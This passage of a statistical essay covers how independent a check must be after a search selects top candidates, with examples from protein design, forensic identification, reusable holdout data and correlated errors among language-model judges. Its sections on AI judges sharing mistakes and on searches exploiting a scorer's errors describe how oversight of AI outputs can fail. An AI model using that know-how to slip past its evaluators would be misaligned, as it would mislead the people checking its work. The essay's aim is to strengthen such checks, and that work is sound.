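The company Onava tested 322 of these designs and detected binding in 35, or 10.9%, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, reported 19%, though in a separate experiment.

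All 322 designs had passed the computer screening, yet nearly nine in ten showed no binding in the laboratory. The screening may still have helped, since random proteins would presumably do much worse. To measure how much it helped, researchers would also have to test some of the designs it rejected.

The assay adds far more evidence. If it detects 95% of real binders and gives a false signal for 1% of other proteins, a positive result raises a design's chance of binding from about 11% to 92%.

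Some of the 35 hits are less secure than others. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 for the target IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. If Onava tested about 64 designs per target, an assay with a 1% false-signal rate would produce an average of 0.6 false hits per target. That would hardly affect the result for IL-17A, but it could easily account for the only hit for TrkA. Repeating the measurement on that one design would be an inexpensive check.

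In a second experiment, the models redesigned parts of antibodies, and 70% of 182 new sequences bound their target. Redesigning part of an antibody is a different task from inventing a binder, so the higher figure doesn't mean the screening was better. Binding is only the first requirement for a drug. According to oaoage, tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later.

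### When the search uses the check as its score

An AI system that searches for formal proofs can run Lean on every attempt and keep the first proof that passes. Lean then both selects the proof and confirms it, so the confirmation can't catch Lean's own errors. This would make confirmation by a face matcher or a reward model worthless, but it does little harm with Lean, which very rarely accepts an invalid proof. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't express the intended theorem, and people can check that by reading the statement, without relying on the search.

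Tests and numerical evaluators have more errors, so reusing them is riskier. If a search selected a program for passing 20 tests, running the same 20 tests again adds no evidence. New tests can add some if they don't all overlap with the old ones, and an exact calculation can add much more.

An assay starts out nearly independent of a docking program or a language model, but it can lose that advantage if researchers repeatedly feed its results into the next round of design. The assay then becomes a scorer, and the search will start to favour molecules that trigger false signals in it. The final check in later rounds would need a different kind of assay, one whose results played no part in the design.

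## What independence a human confirmation needs

A check's independence depends on how people use it as well as on what it measures. A confirmation has to meet three requirements, and meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the others.

The check needs information that the search did not select on. After a face search, that could be a phone record placing the suspect near the scene, but not another look at the same two photos. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reports an experiment that studies of matched pairs could only approximate. The suspect in its lineups was the top-ranked wrong face from a large database, and people made more wrong identifications as a result. The paper recommends using a photo taken close to the time of the crime, because the searches that led to Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff had returned outdated licence photos.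 A recent photo adds some information, since a person who resembled the culprit in an old picture may no longer do so.

The checker also must not know what the search or an earlier checker concluded. In 2024, three examiners at Rhode Island's crime laboratory matched cartridge cases that had come from guns of different designs. According to Scientific American, the shapes of the marks should have ruled out a match immediately, but the examiners focused on the few details that lined up. The verification wasn't blind, which made the problem worse.

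Finally, the checker should have had *no part in the selection*. Suppose a company trains a reward model on the ratings of 50 people, then asks the same 50 to judge the answers it scored highest, without showing them the scores. Hiding the scores doesn't make the raters independent, because the search has already favoured answers that appeal to their particular habits. New raters would avoid that problem, though they may still share habits that most people have.

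### How much error a correlated check repeats

In the normal model used earlier, the best of 1,000 candidates has an average score of 4.58, of which 2.29 is the scorer's error $E$. Suppose the checker makes an error $E'$ of the same typical size, and the two errors have a correlation of $r$. Then

$$E' = rE + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal error that has nothing to do with the scorer. The search selects for a high $E$ but has no influence on $Z$, which still averages zero. The checker's expected error on the top hit is therefore $2.29r$.

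| Correlation $r$ | Checker's expected error | Checker's average rating | Remaining variance of true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.29 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 3.44 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 4.58 | 0.50 |

The last column shows how uncertain the candidate's true quality remains for someone who combines the score and the rating in the best possible way. The variance is 0.50 before the check and $(1+r)/(3+r)$ after it. With a correlation of $r = 1$ it stays at 0.50, so the checker adds nothing.

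More checkers of the same kind won't remove the shared error. If each has a correlation of $r = 0.5$ with the scorer, the average rating from 100 checkers is still 1.15 too high, because averaging cancels only the $Z$ part. Using different information lowers $r$. Telling checkers the result can raise $r$ by pulling their ratings towards the score, and training the scorer on their verdicts can raise it by teaching the scorer their mistakes.

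### When the same mistake fools everyone

When candidates are simply right or wrong, shared error also limits how much unanimous approval can prove. Suppose a share $c$ of wrong top hits fools every checker, and each checker independently accepts a share $a$ of the others. If checkers accept every right candidate, unanimous approval by $k$ of them has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{1}{c+(1-c)a^k}\;\le\;\frac{1}{c}$$

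If $c$ and $a$ are both 5%, the ratio is about 10 for one checker, 19 for two and 20 for three or more. Without shared errors, the ratio for three checkers would be 8,000. With shared errors, if a tenth of top hits are right, approval from even a thousand checkers can't raise the probability that a hit is right above 69%.

The ratio can fall as more people agree. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) models several witnesses who each view a lineup. In a fair lineup, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of lineups are so biased that each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If half of suspects are guilty and every witness picks the suspect, the probability of guilt changes with the number of witnesses as follows.

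| Witnesses, all in agreement | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 13 | 52% |

Witnesses often miss a guilty suspect in a fair lineup, so 13 identifications in a row are very unlikely unless the lineup is biased. Once bias is the most likely explanation, the identifications provide almost no evidence about guilt.

Gunn and colleagues mention that a lineup can be biased because an innocent suspect happens to look more like the culprit than the fillers do. A face search makes that much more common, so a bias rate of 1% is probably far too low for lineups that follow a search. With a bias rate of 10% and the other figures unchanged, the probability of guilt peaks at 77% after two witnesses. The model is crude because a real lineup can be slightly biased and a lookalike won't attract every witness equally.

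Gunn and colleagues connect this result to an ancient Jewish rule. The Sanhedrin, a court that usually had 23 judges in capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. They find that the rule makes statistical sense if a small share of trials are biased, although they admit that judges who talk to each other don't vote independently.

Unanimous approval isn't suspicious when we expect every good checker to approve a correct candidate. For example, six Lean kernels accepted the shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as correct kernels would accept any valid proof. In such cases, adding checkers raises the likelihood ratio toward $1/c$.

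The same limit applies to a test that cryptographers use to find prime numbers. Each round of the test accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the error rate to $2^{-128}$. But Gunn and colleagues estimate a $2.6\times10^{-13}$ probability that, over a month, a random memory fault will make the program accept every non-prime. Because every round runs on the same computer, more rounds barely help after about 21, and error-correcting memory helps much more.

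### What blind checks have achieved

Knowing about other evidence can change how similar two faces seem. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which people compared four suspects with a computer-made picture of a culprit. Participants thought the suspect whom two eyewitnesses had supposedly identified looked most like the picture, although the researchers had chosen that suspect at random.

In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) say they know of only one study of how verification affects firearms examiners. The odds that a second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second was blind to the first's conclusion. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had a higher professional status. The study used real European cases in which the correct answers were unknown, so it shows that colleagues influence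 each other but not how many errors a blind check catches.

At the Houston Forensic Science Center, blind verifiers reached a different conclusion from the first examiner in 8 of 40 firearms examinations (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). If the European ratio applied there, verifiers who knew the first conclusion would have disagreed in only about two of the 40. In all eight cases, the examiners agreed after a discussion. The discussion may have led them to the correct conclusion, but the more senior examiner may also have prevailed, so a laboratory should keep a record of the original disagreement.

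Verification that isn't blind can still catch errors. *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) reports fingerprint conclusions from 109 examiners, some of which other examiners verified. The verifiers knew the original conclusion, but in 15 decisions about wrong identifications, they never agreed with the error. When verifiers saw two earlier conclusions, they repeated 3.5% of the wrong identifications.

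These results are encouraging, but zero out of 15 is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%. Pacheco and colleagues also suspect that many of the original errors were clerical, and a clerical error is much easier to catch than a false match to a lookalike print. The two groups of verifiers saw different prints, so comparing them can't show how much harm the extra conclusion did.

The evidence on missed matches is better. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that a blind second examiner would repeat 19% of them. When the original examiners saw the same prints months later, they repeated 30% of their own misses, so having a different examiner check the prints helps more than having the same examiner look again.

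### Controlling what examiners see

A checker can't be ignorant of everything, because they eventually have to see the candidate. Linear sequential unmasking controls when they see it. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert who studies a questioned document before seeing any of the suspect's writing. An expanded version of the method orders information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. *Biased and Biasing* applies the same idea to detectives, who should watch camera recordings before reading eyewitness testimony.

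Dutch police combine this procedure with blind checks, as Gibb and Riemen describe. One examiner starts a fingerprint search and another reviews the candidates. If the second examiner finds a match, two more separately analyse the crime scene print before seeing the candidate. These two don't know the suspect's name or each other's conclusions, and they don't work on cases from their own region. If they disagree, three further examiners study the print and discuss it. If those three can't agree either, the most cautious conclusion stands.

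The full procedure can involve eight people, and police often skip the last stage because other fingerprints have already identified the same person. The extra labour is easier to justify when a single print is the main evidence.

Even the two Dutch verifiers can guess that a colleague has found a match, because they receive a print only after that happens. The American ballistics database creates a stronger expectation of a match. Scurich and Albright report that its output includes an instruction for a trained examiner to confirm the lead.

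Expectation also seems to have contributed to errors in a 2023 proficiency test for firearms examiners, which Scurich and Albright analyse. Examiners compared four bullets with a known gun that had fired none of them. On the three difficult bullets, 19% of answers were wrong identifications, and some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet must match. One examiner who made this error said a colleague who knew the conclusion had verified it. The test materials varied from one examiner to another, so the 19% isn't a reliable estimate of the error rate in casework.

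### Fresh data for the final test

Statisticians keep a check independent of the search by setting aside *holdout data* that the search never uses. This protection weakens if people keep consulting the same data. Suppose a team tests 100 versions of a program on the same 1,000 held-out questions. Every version has a true accuracy of 50%, and their errors are unrelated. Chance gives each result a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so the best version appears to be about 54% accurate. Choosing that version makes the holdout data part of the search, and the winner would average 50% on 1,000 new questions.

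New data can be expensive, so *The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a way to protect old data. Analysts never see the holdout itself. Each time they test an idea, a program compares its result on the training data with its result on the holdout. If the two roughly agree, the program returns only the training result. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. The analysts therefore learn very little about the holdout's peculiarities and can't easily select for them. This protection is guaranteed for only a limited number of disagreements, after which the team needs new data.

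The same principle applies to human checkers. If a company uses a panel to choose among a hundred versions of a model, the panel's judgments become part of the search, and its approval of the winner will be too favourable. This is true even if the company reserved the panel for final judgments and kept its verdicts out of training.

Neither method removes an error that affects both the old and the new data, such as a general preference for confident answers. Correcting such an error requires another source of information, such as an answer key or what happened when someone followed the advice.

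### Errors that language models share

Some developers have several language models judge an answer, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have agreed a third of the time. In the second, with 349 models, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

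More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). One plausible reason is that good models no longer make the easy, idiosyncratic mistakes, so their remaining errors are on questions that mislead all of them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern. Models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which model was right.

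Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one on average. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time.

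Kohli's figures also show how much unanimity adds to a single judge's verdict. An average judge was right on about 675 items and wrong on 325. The other eight judges all gave the same answer on 290 (43%) of the items that judge got right and 29 (9%) of those the judge got wrong, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 4.8. Even if they had agreed on every right answer, the shared errors would have capped the ratio at about 11. Some of the items are ambiguous enough to divide people, so an "error" here can be a defensible reading.

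Researchers often express shared error as an *effective number* of independent judges. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation $\rho$ of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise this number above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. The corresponding figures for people on Kohli's three datasets ranged from 4.0 to 5.8, so people also share errors, but apparently fewer.

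In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each of these three picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. When one is wrong, another therefore has about a 60% chance of making the same mistake.

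Weaker models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones (average correlation 0.07). From these figures, if one leading model has chosen an answer, agreement from a second leading model multiplies the odds that the answer is right by about 1.6. Agreement from a weaker model that is right only 66% of the time multiplies them by about 1.5. But disagreement from the second leading model divides the odds by more than ten, compared with less than two for the weaker model. A strong but similar judge is therefore much more useful for finding errors than for confirming answers.

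These correlations come from ordinary test questions, and agreement on top hits may be even weaker evidence. The correlation between right-or-wrong verdicts differs from $r$ in the normal model, so putting 0.56 into that formula would not give a valid estimate.

### Measuring the false-accept rate with planted controls

The direct way to measure how often a checker accepts wrong top hits is to plant *known-wrong controls* among the real candidates, like fillers in a police lineup, and count how many the checker accepts. Controls for a large search have to come from the same kind of search, or they will probably be too easy to reject.

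For a face or fingerprint search, a laboratory could run the search on a volunteer who isn't in the database and use the top hit as a control. For a language model, researchers can run the usual best-of-N search on problems with known answers and use the wrong top hits as controls. The controls should come from searches of the same size as the real ones, because a checker who rejects the best wrong answer out of 10 may accept the best out of 10,000.

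If the checker accepts none of 300 controls, the false-accept rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence; if the checker accepts three, the limit is about 2.6%. The likelihood ratio also depends on the share of right candidates the checker accepts, so the test also needs known-right controls. A checker who accepts 95% of those and fewer than 1% of the wrong ones gives a likelihood ratio of at least 95 for top hits of that kind.

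Some laboratories already plant test cases. The Houston laboratory completed 901 between 2015 and 2018, all with satisfactory results. The fingerprint comparison tests used prints from staff whom the laboratory had enrolled in the local database under false names. The correct answer was in the database, so these cases mainly tested whether examiners would find it. Houston could test for false accepts by submitting prints from staff without enrolling them.

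*A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (2018) did include comparisons of cartridge cases known to come from different guns. Examiners reached 22 conclusions about them, and none was misleading. With so few conclusions, the true error rate could still be as high as 13%.

A small laboratory can take years to run 300 known-wrong controls. Houston's monthly targets for 2018 were about ten planted fingerprint comparisons and one planted firearms case. If all of them were known-wrong controls, reaching 300 would take two and a half years for fingerprints and 25 years for firearms. Several laboratories could pool their results, but the average might hide an examiner who makes many more errors than the others.

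Materials for most of Houston's planted cases cost little, but the blood samples cost almost $29,000 in 2018. Labour costs more, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Controls for language models are much cheaper when an answer key exists, but judging them still takes people's time.

Controls also make blind verification more effective. If a verifier's queue regularly includes wrong top hits, receiving a print no longer implies that a colleague has found a match. Someone outside the team must track the controls so that a false match never reaches a detective or a court. In Houston, a separate quality division does this.

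### Whether checkers can recognize a control

Examiners may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made both kinds of error more often on disguised samples than on declared ones. *Blind testing in firearms* also warns that declared tests may inflate accuracy.

Tests are hard to disguise. Houston's analysts recognized 51 of the 901 planted cases. Some had unusually neat handwriting on the forms, and a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner recognized a planted case because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before. To learn what gave the tests away, the laboratory gave a gift card to anyone who spotted one and charged $1 for a wrong guess.

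If checkers recognize a share $s$ of the controls and reject all of those, the measured false-accept rate is $1-s$ times the true rate. At Houston's overall 6%, the effect is negligible. But if checkers recognized half of 300 controls, only the other 150 would test them, and accepting none of those would put the upper limit on the false-accept rate at 2% instead of 1%. Asking checkers to report suspected controls makes this correction possible, as long as they report honestly.

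A control can also be too easy to reject even when checkers don't recognize it as a test. If real top hits come from blurred surveillance images and the controls come from clear portraits, checkers may reject the controls because the differences are easier to see. Correcting for recognized controls would not fix this. The best protection is to pass the controls through the same cameras, software and database as real cases, then compare the two groups on image quality and search score. If the controls have lower scores, the measured error rate probably underestimates the risk from real lookalikes.

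The number of controls matters too. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* notes that the mix of matching and non-matching prints can affect examiners' decisions, and that this mix may differ between studies and casework. An examiner who expects many wrong candidates may demand stronger evidence before accepting any candidate. That caution could be useful, but a rate measured while controls are common may not hold after a laboratory stops planting them.
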